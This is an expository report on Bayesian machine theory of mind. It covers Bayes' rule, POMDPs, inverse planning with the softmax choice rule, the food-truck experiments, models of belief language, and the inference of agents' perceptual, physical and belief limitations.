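# Bayesian machine theory of mind: reasoning under uncertainty about another agent's beliefs, goals and limitations

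## Another agent's mind as an unknown quantity

Bayesian machine theory of mind is an approach, used in both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, to inferring what someone else believes, wants and can do from how they behave. An artificial agent that takes this approach keeps a probability distribution over the possibilities, updates it while watching, and uses it to choose its own actions. This report calls the agent doing the modelling the observer, and the person or machine it models the other agent.

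The term "theory of mind" comes from the study of apes. The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* credits it to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it to mean attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. Their evidence came from a chimpanzee called Sarah, who watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and then chose the photograph of the solution in 21 of 24 trials. They thought Sarah attributed to the person both a purpose (getting the bananas) and knowledge (how to get them). They also considered the possibility that she attributed only the purpose and then picked what she would have done herself.

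Machine theory of mind is the attempt to build the same ability into an artificial system. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as inferring hidden mental states from observable traces of behaviour, and its model still separates what an agent wants from what it knows.

### Beliefs, goals and limitations as hidden variables

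Someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this scene to show how quickly people supply an explanation: the person is hungry and looking for food. The person's goal is to get food, and they believe the fridge may contain some. They also have a limitation, which is that they can't see through the fridge door, so they have to open it to check.

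"Mental state" here means only the hidden variables in a model of behaviour. The observer cannot see them directly, but their values make some actions more probable than others. They need not correspond to anything in a brain or a circuit. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) notes that people deal with one another fairly well without trying to estimate the activity of one another's neurons.

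Doering and colleagues study simulated pedestrians whose goals and beliefs are written out as explicit variables. Each pedestrian moves around a map with 24 destinations in six categories. Its goals are fixed preferences over the categories and over the places within each. Its beliefs are 24 yes-or-no entries, one for whether it thinks each place is open. The set of mental states that the observer considers possible is its hypothesis space, and it grows fast. The 24 yes-or-no beliefs alone allow nearly 17 million combinations.

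An agent's limitations are easier to forget than its beliefs or goals. Mao and colleagues list limits on what people know, what their minds can process and how much time they have. An observer that ignores these limits can mistake ignorance for preference. For example, a pedestrian who walks past an open café because they wrongly think it has closed looks the same as one who doesn't like coffee.

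### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns an observed action into a revised opinion about the mind behind it. For a hypothesis *m* about the other agent's mental state and an action *a*:

P(*m* | *a*) = P(*a* | *m*) × P(*m*) / P(*a*)

P(*m*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observer sees the action. P(*a* | *m*) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. P(*m* | *a*) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the observer sees the action. The divisor P(*a*) is the probability of the action averaged over all the hypotheses, and its only role is to make the posteriors sum to one.

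Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she moves erratically on the way to wherever she was going. Perhaps she changed her mind, or had a letter to post and has now posted it. Suppose she turned beside a mailbox, and give the three stories some invented numbers:

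| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of turning here | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination, erratic walker | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Prone to change destination | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Had a letter to post first | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The letter was the least probable explanation at first but is now the most probable, because it is the only one under which a turn at that spot was at all likely. The other explanations together still have a third of the probability.

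Most of the difficulty is in filling in the likelihood column, because the observer needs a model of how someone with given beliefs and goals would act. Baker and colleagues use a planning algorithm for this. They compute what a roughly rational planner would do under each hypothesis and compare that with what the other agent did, which is why the method is called inverse planning.

### Why a best guess is not enough

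An observer who kept only "she had a letter to post" and ignored the other two rows would be using a point estimate, a single best guess treated as certain. Whether the discarded information matters depends on what the observer has to do next, and expected utility is the usual tool for deciding that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In one version of its umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 4 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 2 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though rain is more likely. A walker who treated that best guess as certain would compare 4 with 2 and take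 the umbrella.

With these utilities, the best choice changes at a probability of two thirds. Two people who both expect rain, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.9, should therefore make opposite choices. The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about another agent's mind. Two household robots may both guess that a guest wants the window shut, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.95. If shutting it would annoy a guest who wanted air, and asking is little trouble, the less certain robot has reason to ask first, while the other can shut the window without asking.

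Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but faces four main challenges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The most serious here is imprecise probability, because an observer may have no good grounds for assigning a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7.

### Acting without seeing everything

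The umbrella example involves one choice, but most behaviour is a sequence of choices, and what a person sees along the way depends on the earlier ones. Someone hunting for lost keys opens a drawer partly to get the keys and partly to find out whether they are there. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six components: the possible states of the world (where the keys are, where the searcher is), the available actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, the rewards, the possible observations, and the probability of each observation after each action.

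The agent in a POMDP never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over states, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues concluded that storing only the most probable state is insufficient in general, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account to know when to stop and read a map.

Their smallest example is a row of four squares with the goal on the third. The other three look identical. A move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put. At the start, the agent gives each of the three blank squares a probability of one third. After it moves east and sees no goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still sees no goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has seen only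 blank squares, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because two moves east from most other places would probably have shown it the goal.

In machine theory of mind, an observer can use a POMDP to plan its own actions, treating the other agent's mental state as part of what it cannot see. It can also use one to model the other agent, who might be searching for their own keys with an incomplete view of the room. Baker (2012) proposed in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that people do the latter, and that models of approximately rational planning, including POMDPs, capture the core of what people assume about one another.

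### Three ways to be unsure

An observer's uncertainty about another mind has three sources, and more evidence does not cure them equally well.

The central difficulty in inferring another agent's mind, according to Doering and colleagues, is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues showed to their participants, one path around a wall was the shortest route to two different goals, and people split their bets evenly until the walker had passed the wall. A few more steps then revealed the goal. In other cases, no amount of behaviour would resolve the ambiguity. The question of which hypotheses behaviour could ever distinguish is called identifiability.

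Agents also act noisily, hesitating, slipping and taking detours for no reason. Baker and colleagues represent this with a parameter β. When β is high, the other agent nearly always takes the best available action, and it does so much less reliably when β is low. β therefore determines how much each action counts as evidence. An observer that expects a lot of noise needs many steps to become as confident as one that expects little noise would be after a single step. Watching for longer reduces the effect of noise on the observer's estimate of the goal, but the next step remains as unpredictable as before.

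The observer's own model may also be wrong. It would be if the table above left out the letter, and with it the possibility that the woman changes destination. Baker and colleagues tested a model like this, which allowed only a single fixed goal, and they point out that it can explain the woman's turn only by treating her behaviour as noisy. This error seems easy to miss, because the posterior still sums to one and nothing in it shows that the true explanation is missing. If she posts a letter every morning, the observer becomes increasingly certain that she is erratic.

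How much this matters depends on how closely the observer's assumptions fit the other agent's behavior. In their simulation, Doering and colleagues treat a Bayesian inverse planner as the approximate upper limit on performance, because its assumptions match the way the simulator generates paths. They also say that such hand-written assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings. Expected utility, for example, may be a sound standard for the observer's own choices, but it predicts many real human decisions badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on it acknowledges.

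### From game theory to language models

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered players who do not know each other's payoffs. Each player's best choice depends on what she thinks the other's payoffs are, what she thinks he thinks hers are, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by assuming that a lottery assigns each player a "type", which fixes that player's private information and preferences, and that everyone knows the lottery's odds. Psychologists later applied the same mathematics to everyday human judgement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated understanding an action as inverting a model of rational action. Their 2009 paper compared several such models with people's judgements, and Baker's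 thesis extended the approach to beliefs and desires together.

Researchers then began to learn the model instead of writing it by hand. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network on the behaviour of many simulated agents, so that its weights served as a prior over agents in general and its summary of one agent's past behaviour served as a posterior. *ToMCAT* (2025) applied the method to teams. In the 2020s researchers turned to language models, after early reports that some did well on false-belief tests. These tests check whether a reader expects a character to look for an object where she left it, even though someone has since moved it without her knowledge. Later studies found that small changes to the stories could make the models fail.

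### The definition of June 2026

All this work went on without an agreed statement of the problem. Mao and colleagues complained in 2023 that the field had no standard task by which to compare its models. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers what he presents as the first rigorous definition. Machine theory of mind, on this account, is the problem of learning a mapping

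*f* : 𝒜 × ℰ → ℳ

from agents (𝒜) in environments (ℰ) to models (ℳ). Each model *m* : ℰ → 𝒪 is in turn a mapping from the environment, as the observer perceives it, to a collection of "insights" (𝒪) about the agent, such as its intention, its emotional state or its most likely next decision. A second version lets *f* depend only on the class of agent and leaves the environment to *m*. An observer can then meet a stranger with a model of, say, drivers in general, and move to a model of this driver as evidence accumulates. Both mappings may change over time.

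Eight principles accompany the definition. Under the first seven, the observer should keep learning, start from a simulation of itself when it has no evidence, learn by watching and by interacting, combine simulation with hypothesis testing, seek evidence that resolves ambiguities, handle beliefs about beliefs, and produce many kinds of insight. Principle 8 is that the whole process is "intrinsically uncertain", because nobody can observe another's mental states directly. A realistic system should therefore represent how its uncertainty depends on the quantity and quality of its data.

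Cuzzolin writes that Bayesian methods are the mainstream choice for this representation, but he would like to see sets of probability distributions tried as well. A set would suit an observer who cannot choose between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. Cuzzolin also classes the uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that new information can reduce it, but this is not always true. New information does little for an observer whose hypothesis space omits the truth, and it cannot help an observer decide between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

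The definition is also loose because it counts a likely next decision as an insight. A system that only forecast actions could arguably satisfy it, though not the principle that asks for many kinds of insight. Doering and colleagues explain what such a system would lack. It could predict that a pedestrian will go to their usual café, but not where they would go if they came to believe the café had closed. To predict that, the observer must represent beliefs and goals as separate variables and infer both from the same few steps.

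## Inferring beliefs and goals together from behaviour

An observer needs a model of how beliefs and goals produce movement to infer both from a pedestrian's few steps. In inverse planning, the observer assumes that the other agent looks around, updates its beliefs to fit what it sees, works out a plan that would serve its goals if those beliefs were right, and acts on the plan. Only the action is visible, so the observer has to infer from it what the agent saw, believed, wanted and planned.

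*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this think that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. An observer that took people's goals to be the places where they end up could not reach this answer, because the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

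### The chain as a formula

For a single look and a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* the situation (where the trucks, the buildings and the student are), *P* what the student sees, and *D* his desires. *B* stands for two beliefs, *B*₀ before he looks and *B*₁ afterwards. The formula uses ∝, "proportional to", because it leaves out the divisor in Bayes' rule.

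The prior is Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*). The student's initial belief is a probability distribution over which truck is parked where, and his desires are numbers representing how much he would enjoy each truck. Baker and colleagues spread the prior roughly evenly over a grid of these beliefs and desires.

Pr(*P* | *S*) describes perception. In this model, the student sees whatever lies in his direct line of sight and nothing behind a wall.

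The term Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) describes how he learns. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he rules out every possibility in which something else occupies that spot. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer his beliefs and goals, and assumes that he also uses it to update his own beliefs.

Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) describes planning. The student solves a POMDP in which every step has a small penalty, so walking around the building is worthwhile only if he might find something better there. Looking behind the building is part of a good plan for getting lunch rather than a separate wish.

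The situation *S* does not appear in the planning factor, so the student's actions depend on the trucks' locations only through his beliefs about them. This lets the observer explain why he walks towards a truck that isn't there. The maze model in the 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues did not allow for such false beliefs, because it assumed that the walker knew the layout.

### The softmax choice rule

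A perfect planner would always take the best action, and then one odd step would rule out the truth. The 2017 model avoids this with the softmax choice rule:

Pr(*a* | *B*₁, *D*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

*U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, given the student's belief and desires, and the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available to him. As in the 2009 model, β sets how reliably he takes the best action, and when β is zero he chooses at random. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility. If two options differ in utility by 1, the better one is nine times as probable as the worse one when β is 2.2, and three times as probable when β is 1.1. Mistakes that lose little utility are therefore common, and those that lose a lot are rare. Mistakes are also independent of one another, so the rule cannot represent an error that someone makes every time.

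Baker and colleagues chose the values of β that best fitted their participants' judgements, 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. These values measure how reliable the participants expected a walker to be, not how reliable real walkers are.

### Two cupboards

For a smaller example, suppose Ana walks into a kitchen where the observer knows the coffee is in the left cupboard and the tea is in the right one. The observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to Ana wanting coffee and 0.5 to her wanting tea. It also assigns 0.8 to her knowing where they are and 0.2 to her believing they are the other way round. She takes the action that fits her goal and belief with probability 0.9. Softmax gives this probability when β is 2.2 and that action is worth 1 more than the alternative.

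Ana walks left.

| Goal and belief | Prior | Probability of going left | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, correct | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Coffee, swapped | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tea, correct | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Tea, swapped | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The probability that Ana wants coffee is now 0.74. The probability that she has the places swapped is still 0.20, as it was before she moved, but the observer has learned how her belief depends on her goal. If she wants coffee, she almost certainly knows where it is, whereas if she wants tea, there is a 69% chance (0.18 out of 0.26) that she is mistaken.

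She opens the left cupboard, sees the coffee, and now knows where both things are. Then she turns right. Her old belief no longer affects her choice, so the probability of this turn depends only on her goal. It is 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she wants coffee.

| Goal and initial belief | Before the turn | Probability of turning right | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, correct | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.23 |
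| Coffee, swapped | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Tea, correct | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.23 |
| Tea, swapped | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.53 |

The probability that Ana wants tea has risen from 0.26 to 0.76, and the probability that she started with a false belief has risen from 0.20 to 0.53. The turn is only indirect evidence about her earlier belief. It suggests that she wants tea, and someone who wants tea and first went left was probably mistaken.

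This is why the observer has to infer beliefs and goals jointly. If it had stored only two separate probabilities after the first step, 0.74 for "coffee" and 0.20 for "swapped", and discarded the table, it would still reach 0.76 for tea after the turn, but the probability of a false belief would stay at 0.20. An observer that assumed everyone knows where things are would do even worse. It would be 90% sure of coffee after the first step and back at 50% after the turn, because one step towards the coffee and one towards the tea would cancel out.

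The inference also depends on how reliably Ana is assumed to act on her beliefs and goals. If she took the step that fits them only three times in four, her walk to the left would raise the probability that she wants coffee to just 0.65. If she always took that step, the turn would prove that she wanted tea and had been mistaken.

Baker and colleagues use "joint inference" to mean only that conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other in this way. They do not claim that people consider every combination at once. An observer could settle on a likely desire, revise the inferred belief to match, and then reconsider the desire. Larger problems need some shortcut of this kind.

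### The food-truck experiments

In the first of two experiments, 16 people from an MIT subject pool watched short animations of a triangle moving around a map like the student's campus. The 73 scenarios varied the trucks present, the position of the buildings, and the agent's starting point and path. After each one, participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and how strongly it had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues left out five more scenarios that did not fit the assumption of a rational agent, so they tested the model only on behaviour that it could in principle explain.

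In the second experiment, 176 participants saw the path an agent took while looking for its favourite of three food carts. They couldn't see which cart stood where and had to judge this from the path. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, the agent looks at the north cart, walks on until it can see the west one, then comes back and eats in the north. Nearly everyone concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The agent didn't stop in the north at first, so it was hoping for something better than what it saw there. It then came back without checking the east, which makes sense only if it had found the Afghan cart closed in the west.

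Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent's beliefs are always true, and another assumed that walking takes no effort. The third was a motion heuristic that did not represent mental states and instead added up weighted cues, such as whether the agent had moved towards a spot. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with people's ratings on scenarios that were not used to fit the model.

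| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model predictably ruined its predictions about beliefs, but it also made its predictions about desires worse, as it does for Ana. Removing the effort of walking did similar harm, because a detour that takes no effort is little evidence of what the walker hoped to find.

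The motion heuristic is a stronger rival to the model because it predicted belief ratings about as well (0.77 against 0.78). The belief ratings alone would give no reason to think that people attribute beliefs by imagining a planner, so the case for the model has to rest on the other results. The heuristic was the worst of all the models at predicting desires. For the cart locations, it needed 48 newly fitted weights and still reached only 0.61, with a very wide uncertainty range (0.10 to 0.83). Its belief predictions also fell into two clusters with little variation inside either, so it captured the broad split in people's answers but missed the finer differences.

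The figure of 0.91 for desires is also weaker evidence than 73 separate successes would be, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Once Baker and colleagues had accounted for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no remaining relation to people's desire ratings. The model still gets the seven types right, which is impressive for such a simple theory.

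Later cue-based models have been stronger than a weighted sum of cues. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, trained a neural network on people's ratings of whether two animated shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial. The network received each video frame as a graph of which shapes were touching. It predicted the ratings of unseen videos better than an inverse planner did. The inverse planner did better on 100 further videos with new layouts and goals, though it used thousands of times as much computing. People were not asked about the shapes' beliefs, so the study doesn't settle how people infer beliefs.

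People may use both methods. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 people as they watched videos of this kind. The cue-based network and the inverse planner each explained some of the neural response that the other did not, both in a brain region known for social perception and in one known for reasoning about minds. The team had expected the network to match the first region and the planner to match the second. In an exploratory analysis, the match with the network peaked in the early and middle parts of a video, while the match with the planner built up towards the end. This would fit people forming a quick impression from cues, then reasoning more slowly about goals.

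### Human judgement and the truth

All these correlations measure how closely a model matches people's judgements, not whether those judgements are correct. The first food-truck experiment could not test correctness, because the agent was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs.

In *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) criticise most tests of theory of mind for asking about fictional characters. These characters have no mental states, so the "correct" answer is whatever most people say or whatever the test's designers deduced. Long and colleagues instead filmed mock job interviews and privately asked the interviewers and candidates what they were thinking, for example how well the candidate thought the interview had gone. They then scored 55 viewers against those reports. How accurately viewers judged a person's thoughts was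 related to how accurately they judged that person's personality, but the strength and even the direction of the link varied with the trait and the question.

People's judgments of goals are often wrong when checked against the true goals. The program that generated Malik and Isik's 500 videos gave the shapes neutral goals in 296 of them. In 200 of those, the most common human rating was "friendly" or "adversarial". A model that matched these ratings perfectly would have been wrong about the shapes' goals in all 200.

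Real players' goals are also hard to infer. In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Fitch and Kvam (2026) had people steer an on-screen ship with orders to attack, avoid or inspect another ship. They showed clips of the eight best players to 281 viewers, who named the right goal about 64% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Neural networks trained on other players' movements, labelled with their true goals, scored between 66% and 72%. The best network combined simple movement statistics with estimates from a psychological model of approach and avoidance. Humans were much better than the networks at spotting avoidance within the first second, but much worse at recognising attackers. Fitch and Kvam suggest that viewers may mistake an attacker who keeps missing for someone inspecting, because they underestimate how hard the ship is to steer.

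Baker and colleagues distinguish between matching human judgements and being right about the person judged. When people walk to get food, they may well plan efficiently, so an inference that assumes efficient planning will tend to be true as well as human-like. In other areas of life, people might wrongly expect others to be rational. A model that assumes efficient planning could then describe the observer very well but the person being observed poorly. An artificial observer that has to help or avoid someone needs to be right about that person, so testing its inferences against known goals is more useful than showing that they correlate highly with onlookers' judgements.

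### Learning about the world from someone who knows it

In the second food-truck experiment, people reasoned about an agent's mind to learn about carts that only the agent could see. An observer can learn about the kitchen from Ana in the same way. Suppose that the observer does not know which cupboard holds the coffee and gives each a probability of 0.5. It knows that Ana wants coffee, and it trusts her knowledge of the kitchen as before. If she walks left, the probability that the coffee is on the left rises to 0.74. If the observer has no idea whether she wants coffee or tea, the probability stays at 0.5. The same happens if it knows her goal but thinks that she is as likely to be mistaken as not. An observer can learn about the world from other people's behaviour only if it has some idea of both what they want and what they know.

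Watching also takes time. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether watching is worth the time. In their treasure-hunt game, a player has to reach a particular chest, which may lie behind a coloured barrier. Passing the barrier requires an amulet of the same colour, which only one of several wizards has. A second character knows which wizard has it, but may be after a different chest. At each turn, the player can pay a little to watch this character take a step, or pay more to take a step of their own.

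The model of Ying and colleagues infers the character's likely goal from its steps so far and simulates where it might go next. It then estimates what the player would save by watching, averaged over the possible goals, and watches only if that is better than setting off at once. Across 54 game levels, the number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched, about as high as the correlation between two halves of the participants (0.80). On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, by which time the character's turn had shown which wizard was the right one. With two more wizards on the same map, they watched for 7. When the player needed a red amulet and the character was heading for blue wizards, most people didn't watch at all.

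People and the full model both spent an average of 77 points per level. A version that assumed the character always wanted the same chest spent 84. A version that inferred goals but left out the option of acting alone spent 79, but with standard errors of about 4, that 2-point difference is only weak evidence. There is therefore stronger evidence that people reason about the other character's goal than that they weigh the option of acting alone exactly as the model does.

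### Sentences about belief

People talk about beliefs as well as inferring them. A listener who had watched Ana could judge how plausible the sentence "Ana thought that the tea was on the left" is, even though nobody can see her belief. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* that the listener checks the sentence against an inverse planner's posterior. Their system uses a language model to translate the sentence into a logical formula, then adds up the probabilities of all the mental states in which the formula is true, which gives 0.53 for the sentence about Ana.

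In a test of the model, 100 people watched a player move through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were inside closed boxes. A player who needs a blue key and walks straight past a box presumably believes that the box doesn't contain one. The model's answers correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of the player's goal and at 0.92 with their ratings of sentences about the player's beliefs. For a version that assumes the player simply tries to get closer to the gem, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.04, because a player often has to walk away from a gem to fetch a key. Rules of thumb about distance work well enough in the food-truck task, but they fail when plans have intermediate steps.

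The ratings were not quite posterior probabilities, however. They fitted better (0.92 against 0.86) on the assumption that people give every sentence an even chance to begin with, and then report how strongly the behaviour favours it over its negation:

P(behaviour | sentence true) / [P(behaviour | sentence true) + P(behaviour | sentence false)]

Ana's two moves have a probability of 0.41 if she had the places swapped and 0.09 if she didn't, so this measure gives 0.82, while the posterior is 0.53. The posterior is lower because it includes the prior, which reflects that people usually know their way around the kitchen. A machine that treated people's ratings as probabilities would overestimate how often beliefs are false.

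In that first model, the player always knew where the keys were. Ying and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024). Each hypothesis about the player's mind now includes the probabilities the player assigns to what is in each box, so the observer can be confident that the player is uncertain. Words such as "might" and "believes" are defined by thresholds on those probabilities. "The player thinks there might be a key in box 2" is true if the player assigns that a probability of at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must".

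This lets the model capture some fine distinctions. In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back to box 3. People then become only slightly less willing to say that the player initially believed box 3 was empty. The player might have been convinced that box 3 was empty, or might have just thought the key was more likely to be in box 2, and both beliefs would produce the same walk.

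The full model's correlation with participants' ratings of sentences that other participants had written was 0.76. A version that allowed no false or uncertain beliefs reached 0.10. A version that couldn't plan for keys reached 0.40 overall and 0.07 on beliefs the player held at the start. Ying and colleagues had tuned the thresholds to these same ratings, which somewhat favours the full model, but they report that it still beat the reduced versions when they deliberately chose unfavourable settings for it.

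### Everyday scenes

Inverse planning is easier in experiments with trucks and mazes because the researcher decides in advance what the agent could have done and how much effort each option would take. An action is informative only by comparison with the alternatives, and in ordinary life nobody gives the observer a list of them.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, get the list from a language model. Their participants read short stories about two people, for instance a pair who bite from the same burrito. The language model proposes other things that the pair might have done, such as fetching a knife or walking away. It then scores every option for how far it satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes each person to the other. An inverse planner does the rest. It counts two kinds of cost:

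cost = effort + discomfort, with discomfort = risk × (1 − *I*)^γ

*I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. Sharing a burrito is awkward for two colleagues but causes a couple almost no discomfort.

Desire, effort and intimacy are alternative explanations for the same bite, just as Ana's goal and belief are alternative explanations for her walk. People who read about the shared burrito inferred a closer relationship, but less so if the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. Readers who were told that the pair had a formal relationship concluded instead that the two must really have wanted the burrito. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model reproduced these shifts closely, with correlations of about 0.99. These correlations are between averages over many stories, and averaging removes most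 of the noise in individual answers.

The fit depended on the planner's structure, not just on what the language model has presumably learned from human writing about what people find awkward. A standard inverse planner that received the same proposed alternatives, but had no term for discomfort, barely responded to the relationship. The structure also carried over to other kinds of exposure, such as lending someone an unlocked phone or sleeping under one blanket, where weights fitted only to the food stories still gave a correlation of 0.98.

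Chen and colleagues model each pair as a single planner with shared desires and shared knowledge of how close their relationship is. This works for a couple at a food truck, but it cannot represent someone who reluctantly takes a bite because the other person offered. That would require modelling the two people separately, each with their own beliefs about the relationship.

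## Inferring what the other agent cannot see, know or compute

So far, the observer in the kitchen has inferred only one of Ana's limits, whether she has mixed up where the coffee and tea are, and has taken the rest as given. It can infer the others in the same way, by adding them to the hypothesis space as hidden variables. Each one changes a different part of the model of how the situation leads to her action.

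| Limitation | What it changes in the model | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted perception | What the agent observes in a given situation | Ana can't read the labels without her glasses |
| Physical limits | Which actions are available | She can't reach the top shelf |
| Wrong beliefs about how things work | The effects she expects her actions to have | She thinks the kettle switches itself off |
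| Unreliable choice | β in the softmax choice rule | She is distracted |
| Systematic bias | How she weighs outcomes when she plans | She eats the biscuit she meant to save |
| Limited planning | How far her search for a plan goes | She boils the water before checking for tea |

### Sight and reach

The model's observation function describes what the agent sees in each situation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses such a function to track what a person knows as they search a set of containers for an object, ruling out the places where they did not find it.

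That model fixes the observation function in advance. To infer how well someone sees, the observer needs at least two candidate functions. Suppose the cupboards have glass doors and Ana opens both before taking the tea. Opening both would be wasted effort if she could read the labels through the doors but sensible if she wasn't wearing her glasses, so it is evidence that she cannot see them clearly.

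Physical limits are harder to detect, because an agent that never does something may be unable to do it or may have no need to. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studies this problem in simulated robots. A helper watches two robots carry an object together and knows where they are taking it. One of the robots has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns only slowly. The helper then replaces the healthy robot and has to carry an object past obstacles with the faulty one.

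The healthy robot makes the fault harder to spot because it compensates and keeps the object on course, but its compensation is also evidence about the fault. For each candidate fault, Ye and colleagues' method predicts how both robots would act in response to each other. It then raises the probability of the faults that best predict what both robots did. The number of candidates ranged from 172 for a pair of fixed arms to 2,665 for a simple rod-carrying task. In all three settings, the helper did nearly as well as one that knew the true fault. The test favoured the method because the demonstrations came from the same model of choice that the helper used to interpret them.

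Sometimes an observer can simulate a partner but cannot write down the probability of what the partner did. In this case, *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) simulates behaviour under each candidate set of abilities and keeps the sets that produce behaviour close enough to what the observer saw.

### Wrong beliefs about how things work

Ana's mix-up is a false belief about where things are. People also have false beliefs about what their actions will do, and these are hard to observe. An engineer can learn how a machine works by recording the result of each action, but the outcome a mistaken person expects never happens, so the observer sees only the action she chose.

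*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers a person's beliefs about how the world behaves from her actions. It assumes that she chooses actions that would work well if those beliefs were true. The method replaces the planner's true probabilities of moving from one state to the next with unknown ones, then searches for the values that make her actions most probable under the softmax choice rule.

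If the observer has watched only one task, this search has a useless solution. The person might believe that every action leads straight to her goal, so anything she did would have seemed sensible to her. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by watching people pursue several different goals, since one set of beliefs then has to explain all the behaviour. They can also assume that people expect only outcomes that some available action could really produce. The observer also has to know the goals. The method can in principle run without them, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. In their simulations, a rival method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

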